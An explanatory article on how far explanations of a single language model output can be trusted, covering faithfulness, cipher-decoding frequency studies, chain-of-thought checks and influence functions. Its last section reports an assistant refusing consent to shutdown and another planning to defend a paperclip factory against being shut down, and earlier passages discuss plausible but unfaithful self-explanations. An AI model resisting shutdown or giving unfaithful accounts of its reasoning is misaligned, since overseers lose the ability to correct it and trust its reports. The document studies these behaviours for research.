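# Can an explanation of a single language model output be trusted?

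## What it means to explain one output

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People who use chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, often want to know why the model gave a particular answer, for example why it advised against a loan or got a sum wrong. In *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024) call an explanation of one output a local explanation and an explanation of the whole model a global explanation.

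Local explanations are easy to get. Anyone can ask a model for its reasons, many models write out some reasoning before they answer, and researchers with enough access can inspect the internal computation or search the training data. But because of how a model produces text, these sources can give different accounts of the same answer, and the answer itself gives a reader little basis for choosing between them.

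### From training text to an answer

Developers begin with pre-training. They take an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and have the model predict how each document goes on. A training algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the real continuation becomes slightly more probable. Nobody writes rules of grammar or arithmetic into the model. The unit of prediction is the token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

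P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

After pre-training, a model continues documents, which is only roughly what a user wants, so developers add post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the weights so that the Assistant's replies suit them better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the usual methods, which include rewarding replies that people prefer and, for mathematics and code, replies that are correct.

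Developers also train some models, known as reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought before the final answer. The model generates the tokens in this chain of thought the same way it generates any others, then computes its answer from text that includes them. The chain of thought can therefore influence the answer, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that the answer follows from it.

Finally, the output usually depends partly on chance. The software that runs the model usually draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, then appends it and repeats. Suppose a user asks for a boat's name and the model gives "Sea" a probability of 30% and "Blue" 20%. Two people who type the same request may well get different names, and they can't tell from the name they get how likely the other one was.

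A model's output often varies between runs even with the random draw switched off, so that the software always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports 1,000 such runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on an open model, Qwen3-235B. The runs gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The answers differed because a server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. Fixing the order made all 1,000 answers match.

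A true explanation of why the eight odd answers said "New York City" therefore has to include how busy the server was. The problem is worse with reasoning models, because small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and change how often the model is right, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

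### Four questions in one

"Why did it say that?" can mean at least four different questions. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguish three, each studied by its own research community: which training data, which internal components and which parts of the input contributed to an output. The fourth, which arises with language models, is what reason the model itself gives. All four can be asked when, for example, a user asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and the model answers "Austin".

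An explanation might name the training text that made "Austin" likely, such as lists of state capitals or articles about Texas. A document contributed if a model trained without it would have given "Austin" a lower probability. The direct check is to remove the document, retrain the model and compare the probabilities. This takes too much computation for a large model, so researchers estimate the result with methods such as influence functions. Zhang and colleagues point out that the direct check also misses interactions between documents. If a thousand pages state that Austin is the capital of Texas, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, though together they may account for the answer. Researchers could account for these interactions by averaging a document's effect over every possible subset of the training data, but *n* documents have 2ⁿ subsets, and each requires more training.

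Someone who asks which internal steps produced "Austin" wants to know whether the model went from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then to "Austin", or straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) uses an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5 to show how to answer such a question. Researchers had drawn an attribution graph, a partial map of the model's internal steps, in which a component associated with Texas became active before the answer. The graph was still a hypothesis, so they tested it by suppressing the Texas component and putting one for California in its place. The model then answered "Sacramento". A claim about an internal step is true if changing the step changes the output in the way the claim predicts.

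That check is also limited because the researchers found the Texas component in a simplified stand-in for the model, although they measured its effect in the real one. Šekrst and Geld still treat it as the best standard available, because the test does not depend on the explanation. They are more critical of a newer tool that turns internal states into English sentences and scores each sentence by whether a second network can rebuild the state from it. A sentence can pass that test by identifying the state and still be wrong about what the state does.

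The parts of the prompt are the easiest to test, since anyone can edit a prompt. A counterfactual is a changed version of an input, used to see whether the output changes too. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" should change the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", while deleting a "please" should leave it the same. A word mattered if such edits to it change the probability of the answer. Redundancy causes the same difficulty here as with training documents. If the prompt mentions both Dallas and Houston, the answer is still "Austin" after either one is deleted.

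Finally, the user can ask the model for its reason and get a self-explanation, such as "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin." The geography is correct, but it explains the output only if the model identified Texas as an intermediate step in reaching its answer. The model writes a self-explanation by predicting tokens, as it writes everything else, and its training text contains many examples of people giving sensible reasons, so it can produce a good reason whether or not that reason affected the answer. Finding out requires going back to the prompt or the model's internal steps and testing what the stated reason implies.

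Two explanations of the same output can both be correct if they answer different questions. The probability a model gives "Austin" can depend on both a thousand web pages in its training data and a component for Texas, because training on those pages helped create the component. So someone who says an output came "from the training data" and someone who says it came "from the model's reasoning" may not actually disagree.

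### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness, a distinction most later work relies on. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its output. An explanation can have either without the other.

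Suppose a school uses a language model to screen applications for a music teaching job. The model recommends rejecting one applicant and gives as its reason that she has taught for only two years, which is true. Someone then tests this reason by editing her application. The model still recommends rejection when the two years are changed to ten, but it recommends an interview when only her home address is changed. These results hold over many runs. The model's explanation was plausible, because a head teacher would accept it, but unfaithful, because the recommendation depended on her address. A faithful explanation would have cited the address and alerted the school to a problem it needed to know about.

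Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning. In this case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, worse than one that nobody believes.

People cannot tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones by reading them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility. Checking whether users make better decisions with explanations than without them does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that claims to show the model's reasons by highlighting parts of the input. It highlights random meaningful words when the model's output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would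 soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly treats utility, or how much an explanation helps a user reach a goal, as separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

An explanation short enough to read probably cannot be perfectly faithful. It leaves out most of a computation over billions of weights, so it will always fail to match the model on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which model, task and inputs. The tests that measure this also depend on assumptions, and Sun's thesis includes a framework for checking whether existing tests of chains of thought are reliable.

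### Many pathways to the same words

Even an impressive output doesn't show how the model produced it. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain that any particular output is "consistent with many different pathways", from plain memorization to creative problem solving. Take the question "What is 347 × 28?", an example from Marks and colleagues. The model could have reached the correct answer, 9,716, by reproducing a worked solution from its training text, by carrying out the multiplication, or by combining a rough estimate of the size with the fact that 7 × 8 ends in 6.

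A language model's output can be both statistical and reasoned, though people often treat these as alternatives. "Statistical" describes what developers trained the model to do, which is to match the frequencies of text, while "reasoned" describes how the model does it on a given occasion. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the training goal reveals little about the mechanism. In multiplication, for example, there are far more possible problems than anyone has written down, so a model that has to predict the answers to unfamiliar ones does best if it has a procedure.

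*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes the standard toy case, modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. On a clock with five hours, numbered 0 to 4, 4 + 3 = 2, and there are only 25 possible sums. A small network trained on 15 of them could get all 15 right either by storing the answers in a lookup table or by using a rule that adds and wraps around, but only the rule works on the other ten. A network can switch from memorizing to using the rule, an effect researchers call grokking. Long after it has memorized its examples, it abruptly begins to get unseen cases right, typically while its internal complexity falls. If 4 + 3 was in the training set, the network will answer 2 both before and after the change, but the correct explanation of that answer is first that it memorized the sum and later that it applied the rule.

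Beckmann and Queloz also discuss Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained only on the written moves of Othello games, without the rules or a picture of the board. It still produced legal moves, even in a quarter of the game tree that the researchers had withheld from training. They could read the state of each of the 64 squares from its internal activity, with error rates as low as 1.7%. One of them compared the model to a crow that overhears games through a window and calls out legal moves. Someone finds seeds on its perch laid out like the board, and when that person rearranges them, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new position. Other researchers later recovered the board with a far simpler decoder, by looking for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Their result considerably weakens the objection that a clever enough decoder will find a board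 in almost any set of numbers.

These are toy systems, but there is similar evidence from ordinary language models. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. For each model, they ranked 5 million training documents by their estimated influence on its answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. For each question, they then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer.

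| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | none |

The documents that ranked high for the mathematical questions often showed a method. Documents that showed how to calculate the slope of a line, in code or in formulas, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. The 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data, so worked answers with more influence may have been outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the sample contained many of the arithmetic steps in question, and the documents with those steps ranked low. They do not deny that models sometimes retrieve answers, or that models' reasoning depends on how common a problem is in the training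 text.

Beckmann and Queloz stress that one model can contain memorized fragments, rough shortcuts and real procedures. It may recall one answer and compute the next, with no difference in tone. Whether an output was "just statistics" must therefore be judged for each output separately, using evidence from outside the output: related prompts, repeated runs, the training data or the model's internal steps.

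Seven cases show what such evidence looks like. The first is about whether a model's success at decoding a cipher can be explained by how often the cipher appears in its training text. The second is about which training documents influenced a model's refusal to be shut down. In the third, researchers compared the internal steps a model used to add 36 and 59 with the model's own description of them. The fourth uses hints placed in a prompt to check whether a chain of thought mentions the part of the prompt that changed the answer. The fifth is about whether a model's explanation of itself helps an observer predict its next decision. The sixth uses blackmail tests and a real incident to examine whether a motive that a model states in its reasoning causes its actions. The seventh is about how many prompts and samples are needed to support a claim about a model, which matters for all four questions.

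## Cipher decoding and the frequency of tasks in training data

A shift cipher hides a message by moving every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, going back to A after Z. With a shift of 13, S becomes F and T becomes G, so "stay here" turns into "fgnl urer". With a shift of 12, it turns into "efmk tqdq". Decoding means counting each letter back by the same number of places, and a person who can do this for a shift of 13 can also do it for a shift of 12.

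However, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Embers of Autoregression* that shift 13 is over 100 times more common than shift 12 in internet text. Online forums conventionally use shift 13, also called rot-13, to hide puzzle hints and plot twists from readers who don't want to see them, while shift 12 has no such use.

This makes ciphers a good test of one popular explanation, that what models get right and wrong depends on training-data statistics, meaning how often words, facts, tasks and styles occur, alone and together, in a model's training text. A model that decodes by a general procedure should do about equally well at shifts of 12 and 13, while a model whose skill depends on the number of examples in its training text should do much better at 13.

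### All 25 shifts

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on 100 English sentences from a news site, each encoded once with each of the 25 possible shifts. Every prompt named the shift and showed an example sentence with its encoding. GPT-4 had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The researchers also counted how often each shift occurs in C4, a large public collection of web text, to estimate how common it was in GPT-4's training data.

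GPT-4 decoded at least 50% of the sentences at shifts 1, 3 and 13, and fewer than 3% at every other shift. Those three shifts are also the most common in C4. Shift 1 is the natural choice for showing how a cipher works, and Julius Caesar used shift 3. The older GPT-3.5 decoded 21% of the sentences at shift 13 and none at any other shift.

For most tasks, it is hard to tell whether a model fails because the task is rare in its training data or because the task is difficult. People write two-digit sums far more often than six-digit ones, so a model that fails on six-digit sums may have seen too few of them, or the sums may be too long for it. Shift ciphers make it possible to separate rarity from difficulty. If bigger shifts were harder because they take more counting, accuracy at shift 2 would fall between accuracy at shifts 1 and 3. But GPT-4 scored 82% at shift 1, 2% at shift 2 and 76% at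 shift 3. The amount of counting can't explain this pattern, but the frequency of each shift in the training data does.

GPT-4 did better at shifts 1 and 3 than at shift 13, even though 13 is by far the most common in C4, so frequency does not explain everything. McCoy and colleagues suggest, but could not check, that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents from C4. Forum posts use shift 13, while shifts 1 and 3 mostly appear in texts that explain ciphers.

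Other tasks showed the same pattern. GPT-4 formed acronyms from the first letters of a list of words with 76% accuracy, but from the second letters with only 3%. It sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32%. Mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common in C4 as mentions of reverse alphabetical order. Sorting numbers helps test whether reverse order is simply harder, because mentions of ascending and descending order are about equally common in C4. GPT-4 sorted numbers into ascending order with 82% accuracy and into descending order with 80%.

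GPT-4 must have learned something about shift 13 that works on new sentences, most likely which letter goes with which, rather than memorized the sentences. The test sentences came from ordinary news, and few if any of them can have appeared on the internet in rot-13. But GPT-4 had not learned, or could not apply, the procedure that covers all 25 shifts. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder than others for a language model. They did not look for the prompt that would produce GPT-4's best performance.

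### Likely and unlikely answers

The same researchers also kept the cipher at shift 13 and varied the message. They started with ordinary sentences such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", swapped in unlikely words to get "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and then shuffled most of the words. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones. The accuracy of letter-by-letter decoding wouldn't depend on whether the message made sense.

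Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of an answer given the evidence to how common the answer is in general, shows why a language model might:

P(answer | ciphertext) ∝ P(ciphertext | answer) × P(answer)

The first term on the right measures how well an answer fits the ciphertext, and the second how likely that answer is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, the first term is zero for every answer except the correct one, so the second makes no difference. For a model that decodes the cipher imperfectly, several answers fit to some degree, and the second term favours the one that looks most like normal English. McCoy and colleagues claim only that GPT-4's task has this form, not that GPT-4 calculates the two terms.

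This account also predicts which mistakes a model will make. To test that, the researchers replaced one word in each ordinary sentence with a similar but unlikely one. GPT-4 changed "owl" to "own" in "a bridge of their owl", "otters" to "others", and "beige" to "big" in "a very beige responsibility". Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 wrote the likelier word more often than the correct word. At shift 10, where GPT-4 could hardly decode at all, it sometimes answered with famous lines unrelated to the message, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

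*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example from a later model, GPT-4o, which had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. The model described the method correctly but answered "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right, but the first should have been "rakibo", which isn't a word, whereas "ranker" is. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) goes further by using ciphertexts that contain no evidence for any particular shift. If a model still favors one shift when asked which was used, the preference must come from the model.

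### Counting numbers in the training text

Nobody outside OpenAI could count how often anything appeared in GPT-4's training data. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, avoided this problem by studying GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights. Its training text, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public. They counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appeared in the Pile, and how often numbers and units of time appeared within five words of each other.

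Then they asked the model questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", with the first number below 100 and the second between 1 and 50. For each first number they worked out the average accuracy, ranked the numbers by frequency, and took the difference between the two ends:

gap = accuracy on the most frequent tenth − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right, and its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on problems with common numbers than on those with rarer ones. The gap was 89.9 points when Razeghi and colleagues ranked problems by how often the first number occurred near the correct answer. The model did much better on addition, getting 88.2% right, and the gap between common and rarer numbers was 16.8 points. Even the rarer numbers occur millions of times in the Pile.

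Razeghi and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim, and several other things could produce such a gap. Frequent numbers tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87. The count also measures how often a number appears, not how often people multiply by it, and most 24s on the internet are probably in dates, prices and times. The way the software splits numbers into tokens could also contribute. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) lists both tokenization and frequency as things that any comparison of numerical answers has to control for, and cites an experiment by Singh and Strouse in which tokenization changed a leading model's accuracy at arithmetic.

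The size of a number probably doesn't fully explain how accurately GPT-4 counts. When McCoy and colleagues had it count the words in lists of up to 100, its accuracy correlated more strongly with how common the correct number is in web text (a rank correlation of 0.84) than with the number's size (0.70). When shown 29 letters, it counted 30. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for facts. How often the two halves of a fact occurred together in the training text predicted how regularly a model encoded that kind of fact internally (r = 0.82), and did so better than the frequency of either half. All of these findings are correlational.

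One of Razeghi and colleagues' tasks is an exception to the trend. Given 16 examples, GPT-J converted decades into years perfectly, whether the numbers were common or rare. The task only requires adding a zero, and frequency may stop mattering once a model has a rule that simple. However, Razeghi and colleagues acknowledge that they may have counted the wrong thing.

### Changing the frequency

Testing whether frequency is a cause requires changing it and training the model again. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, did this with OLMo, an open family of language models. They invented two tasks that ordinary text is very unlikely to contain. The first was to compare two tokens by a made-up ordering of 100 random tokens, and the second was addition on a clock face, with random tokens in place of numbers. Each task had 10,000 possible examples. They mixed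 half of these into the normal training text and kept the other half for testing.

The experiments used models with between 4 million and 4 billion weights. In some runs a task came up roughly 1,000 times in each batch of training text, and in others only once every ten batches. The models learned frequent tasks earlier, and only the larger models learned the rare ones. The runs being compared differed only in task frequency, so neither the size of the numbers nor the way people write about them could explain this result.

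The reason seems to be forgetting. Each example of a rare task changes the weights a little. In a small model, training on everything else undoes the change before the next example comes along, while a large model has enough capacity to keep it. Huang and colleagues tested this by keeping the total number of examples fixed but grouping them into bunches with longer gaps between bunches. The models learned the task less well.

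So frequency can be a cause, at least in models with up to 4 billion weights, which are small by current standards. But the larger models also did well on the half of the examples they had never seen, so they had learned a rule from frequent practice.

### The same ciphers with written reasoning

In the first experiment, GPT-4 had to decode without writing out any steps. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had it decode single seven-letter words and write down one letter at a time before giving its answer. This raised its average accuracy from about zero at most shifts to 32%. When they gave it the same problem in numbers instead of letters, its score was nearly perfect, so it could evidently do the arithmetic that decoding requires.

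What was it doing with letters, then? Prabhakar and colleagues considered four possibilities, each of which predicts a different pattern across the 25 shifts:

- If GPT-4 follows the procedure exactly, accuracy should be 100% everywhere.
- If it follows the procedure but sometimes slips, accuracy should fall as the number of steps rises. A shift of 25 can be undone by moving one place forward, so a shift of *n* takes min(*n*, 26 − *n*) steps, and 13 should be the worst.
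- If it relies on what it memorized about common ciphers, accuracy should jump at 13.
- If it leans towards likely text, common words such as "mariner" should come out right more often than nonsense such as "xcbrouw".

All of these except the first were partly right. Accuracy fell from shift 1 to shift 12 and recovered at the high shifts, but it jumped at 13, where it would have been lowest if slips were the only cause. At shift 13 it was 70% for the most common words and 26% for nonsense. All three factors mattered in a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, two other large models of the time, showed similar trends.

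Prabhakar and colleagues also checked whether the letters in GPT-4's chain of thought spelled its final answer. Each row below covers 100 words.

| Words and shift | Chain right, answer right | Chain wrong, answer right | Chain right, answer wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words, shift 13 | 15 | 55 | 1 | 29 |
| Common words, shift 4 | 19 | 34 | 7 | 40 |
| Nonsense, shift 13 | 7 | 19 | 9 | 65 |
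| Nonsense, shift 4 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 78 |

In the first row, GPT-4 gave 70 correct answers, and in 55 of those cases its chain of thought had spelled something else. It might write S, T, A, Z and then answer "STAY". Explaining one of these correct answers by saying that the model had worked out the letters and put them together would be wrong nearly four times out of five. Prabhakar and colleagues suspect that at shift 13 GPT-4 could also go straight from the coded word to the answer, so it could still be right when the chain was wrong. This direct route would have been weaker at shift 4 and almost absent for nonsense words.

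The written chain did contribute to GPT-4's answers, however. When Prabhakar and colleagues told the model to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, accuracy dropped to about the same level as with no chain. A mostly correct string of letters narrows down the possible words even if one letter is wrong.

Training may determine how much a model depends on its written steps. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (October 2026) compared models whose training examples often included intermediate results with models whose examples rarely did.

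The models that had learned to write every intermediate result relied on those results, which made them more accurate but easier to throw off with a planted error. The others tended to reach correct answers through incorrect derivations.

### Reasoning models

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of their tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Developers train reasoning models to do the kind of step-by-step work that GPT-4 did badly, but o1 was still more accurate when the correct answer was likely text. On shift ciphers, it scored 92% when the correct answer was very ordinary text and 47% when the answer was very unlikely text.

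The effect of task frequency was harder to find. On the original tests, o1 did about as well on the rare version of each task as on the common one. But it scored close to 100% on several tests, which left little room for a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the hidden messages were less likely text, it was better at decoding shift 13 than shift 12.

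Task frequency also appeared to affect the length of o1's reasoning. OpenAI hid the chain of thought but reported how many tokens it contained. When forming acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second letters. Sorting showed no such difference, so the effect is not universal.

Later tests support the same conclusion, though none repeats the full experiment. In *CipherBank* (2025), models often replaced a word in the hidden message with a synonym. Errors in letter-by-letter decoding produce misspellings, so a synonym suggests that the model decoded part of the message and guessed the rest from its meaning. When the researchers added noise to 40 of the most predictable messages, the score fell from 24.25 to 5.83 for o1-mini, a reasoning model, and from 59.17 to 25.08 for Claude 3.5, which is not a reasoning model.

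*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tests prompts that spell out a strategy for the task. These prompts helped most at the less common shifts, possibly because they told the model what to do when a letter runs off the end of the alphabet. They also helped weaker reasoning models such as o3-mini on its low setting. If a few lines of instruction can close part of the gap, then models struggled with rare shifts partly because they failed to use a procedure they could follow.

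*Rashid* (2026) gave GPT-5.1, the most recent model in these tests, text in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French with the letters replaced according to a secret key, and asked it to work out the original. The model consistently and wrongly guessed that the hidden language was English. English is a sensible first guess for a puzzle found online, and this problem is much harder than a shift cipher with a known shift.

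### A proof that no training text contained

New mathematics is the best evidence that language models can do well on more than what they have already seen, despite what these results might suggest. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Erdős found that a carefully scaled grid gives slightly more pairs than these arrangements as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that the number of pairs would always grow more slowly than *n*^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero.

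OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics, had disproved the conjecture. The model constructed arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) verified the argument and published a simpler version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

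The model cannot have copied this proof, because nobody had written one. Most experts believed Erdős was right and had mainly tried to prove it, so a model that simply repeated the most common opinion in its training text would have given that answer instead.

Most of the ingredients, however, were already in the literature. Erdős's grid corresponds to a number system called the Gaussian integers, the numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are integers and *i* is the square root of −1. The proof replaces this system with larger and larger ones that have more symmetry. Number theorists already knew how to build these, and Alon and colleagues trace another key step to an idea that Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used for a different purpose. The new step was to let the number systems grow without limit and apply them to this problem. At one point the model took a needlessly difficult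 route where a published result would have given it more than it needed, which would be unexpected if it were copying.

Mathematicians disagree somewhat about how to describe the achievement. Bloom thinks people missed the construction because finding it required someone who would spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture, persist with other number systems and know the relevant theory. He credits the model with great patience and wide technical knowledge. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, guesses that an expert could have found the proof with only a fairly short series of hints, though he would have recommended it to a top journal without hesitation. Melanie Matchett Wood points out in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model failed to credit very similar ideas in earlier work.

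All of this is compatible with the cipher results. The proof shows that models can do more than repeat what they have read, but they may still do better on common tasks. McCoy and colleagues never said that rare tasks were impossible, and Huang and colleagues found that larger models learn rarer ones. The proof is also little evidence of how often a model succeeds, because OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems and this was the one it announced.

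### What one correct answer shows

The proof is unusual because a single output was enough to settle something, since anyone with the expertise can check that it is correct and no earlier text contained it. A correct decoding of "fgnl urer" settles less, because a model could get there in several ways. It could even have seen the answer, since McCoy and colleagues used this message as an example in 2023. Distinguishing these possibilities requires other prompts, such as the same message at shift 12, or "fgnm urer", which is shift 13 for the meaningless "staz here".

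| How the model decodes | "fgnl urer", shift 13 | "efmk tqdq", shift 12 | "fgnm urer", shift 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts back any number of places | Right | Right | Right |
| Knows the letter pairs for shift 13 only | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Decodes roughly, then picks likely English | Right | Depends how roughly | Wrong |
| Remembers this message | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Three prompts would still not be enough, because models make mistakes on tasks they can mostly do and sometimes succeed on tasks they mostly can't. GPT-4 failed on 18% of the sentences with a shift of 1. An effect of frequency is a difference between two success rates, which a single right or wrong answer can't show. The number of prompts needed to measure that difference depends on its size.

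For the same reason, "it got this right because shift 13 is common" is a weaker explanation of one answer than it sounds. It means the model would have been less likely to succeed if its training text had contained fewer examples of shift 13. That may well be true on average without explaining why the model got a particular sentence right. At shift 2, GPT-4 decoded about two of the 100 sentences correctly, and someone who saw only one of those two would have thought it could decode the cipher.

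## Tracing a refusal to be shut down to training documents

A user told an early AI assistant at Anthropic that an experiment was over and it was time to shut the assistant down, then asked for its consent. The assistant called this "unfortunate news" and refused. "I enjoy living and learning," it wrote, adding that it wanted to continue for as long as possible. Grosse and colleagues published the exchange in 2023 and tried to find which training documents had made such a reply likely.

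There are at least three ways to read the reply. The model may have something like a preference, meaning that it represents itself as an agent with goals and infers that a shutdown would frustrate them. It may be playing the role of a machine threatened with shutdown, which it learned from fiction and articles about AI. Or it may be combining phrases from its training text with little regard for their meaning. Grosse and colleagues treat planning and combining phrases as the two ends of a range, with many possibilities in between.

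Each reading implies something different about the training documents that contributed most to the reply. If the model stitched phrases together, those documents should contain the same wording as the reply. If it copied a role, they should describe similar characters in similar situations, even if the wording differs. If it planned, they might include text about complex plans, though this expectation is much vaguer than the other two.

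### What an influence function estimates

An influence function estimates how an output's probability would change if a document were added to the training data. The estimate comes from the finished model, without retraining, using this formula:

change in log P(reply | prompt) ≈ (1/*N*) × *g*(reply)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(document)

The calculation starts on the right with the gradient *g*(document), a list with one number for each weight in the model. Each number is how fast the document's log-probability rises as that weight increases. Training on the document pushes the weights in the direction of this gradient.

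But the weights can't all move freely, because the model also has to predict the rest of its training text. The Hessian, *H*, is a table of how sharply the average prediction error curves as the weights change, singly and in pairs. Multiplying the push by the inverse, *H*⁻¹, shrinks it on weights where a small change would worsen many other predictions and enlarges it on weights where a change would affect them little. The result, divided by the number of training documents *N*, estimates how far the weights would shift if training had included one more copy of the document.

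The last step is to work out how that shift affects the reply. The gradient *g*(reply) lists how fast the reply's log-probability rises with each weight, and the superscript T means multiplying the gradient and the shift entry by entry and adding up the results. The influence is positive if the shift moves the weights in a direction that makes the reply more likely.

Suppose a model had a single weight and 1,000 training documents, with *g*(document) = 2, *g*(reply) = 3 and *H* = 4. The estimated change would be 3 × 2 ÷ (4 × 1,000) = 0.0015, so one more copy of the document would make the reply about 0.15% more probable. An influence of 1 would multiply the probability by *e*, or about 2.7.

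The largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied has 52 billion weights, so its full Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, too many for any computer to store or invert. They used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers of the network as independent and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. The formula also assumes that training ran until the error could fall no further. Developers of language models stop before that point, so *H* may have no usable inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore changed the definition slightly, estimating a document's effect on a model that is penalized for moving far from its current weights and predictions.

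The other step that takes a lot of computation is calculating *g*(document) for every candidate. Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each, handling dozens of outputs at once to save work. They also ran a separate search on passages that a filter had picked because they shared words with the exchange. The filter takes little computation, but it favours the kind of document that the phrase-stitching account predicts.

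### Church history and a lonely computer

For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential passages had little in common with the exchange beyond short strings of words. One was about Anglican churches in America after the Revolution, which had "grown accustomed to existing" without a bishop. Another was about an Israeli coalition government with "no right to continue existing".

The list for the 52-billion-weight model was very different. The top passage was a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's *2010: Odyssey Two*, in which the crew of a spaceship prepares to leave the computer Hal behind. Hal tells them it enjoys working with human beings and asks why they can't stay, and one of the crew begins to believe it is lonely. The second passage was a story about a man collapsed in a desert who watches a snake and reflects that its bite would at least kill him faster than thirst. The top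 passage from the word-filtered search was a comic monologue about chronic illness, in which the body, brain and bowels argue with each other. Grosse and colleagues see a common theme of wanting to go on living or operating.

Finding a theme in three passages takes some interpretation, and the man in the desert seems fairly resigned to his death. But the smaller model provides a rough control, because the same procedure applied to the same reply produced a list with no such theme.

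Two other outputs showed a similar contrast. In one, the assistant planned to make as many paperclips as possible and to defend its factory against being shut down. A passage that only repeated the word "paper" was highly influential for the small model, while the large model's top passages were mostly about the dangers of powerful AI. In the other, the assistant said it wanted to gather resources and defend itself against hostile agents. For the small model, an influential passage came from a page about Minecraft servers, where players also gather resources and defend themselves.

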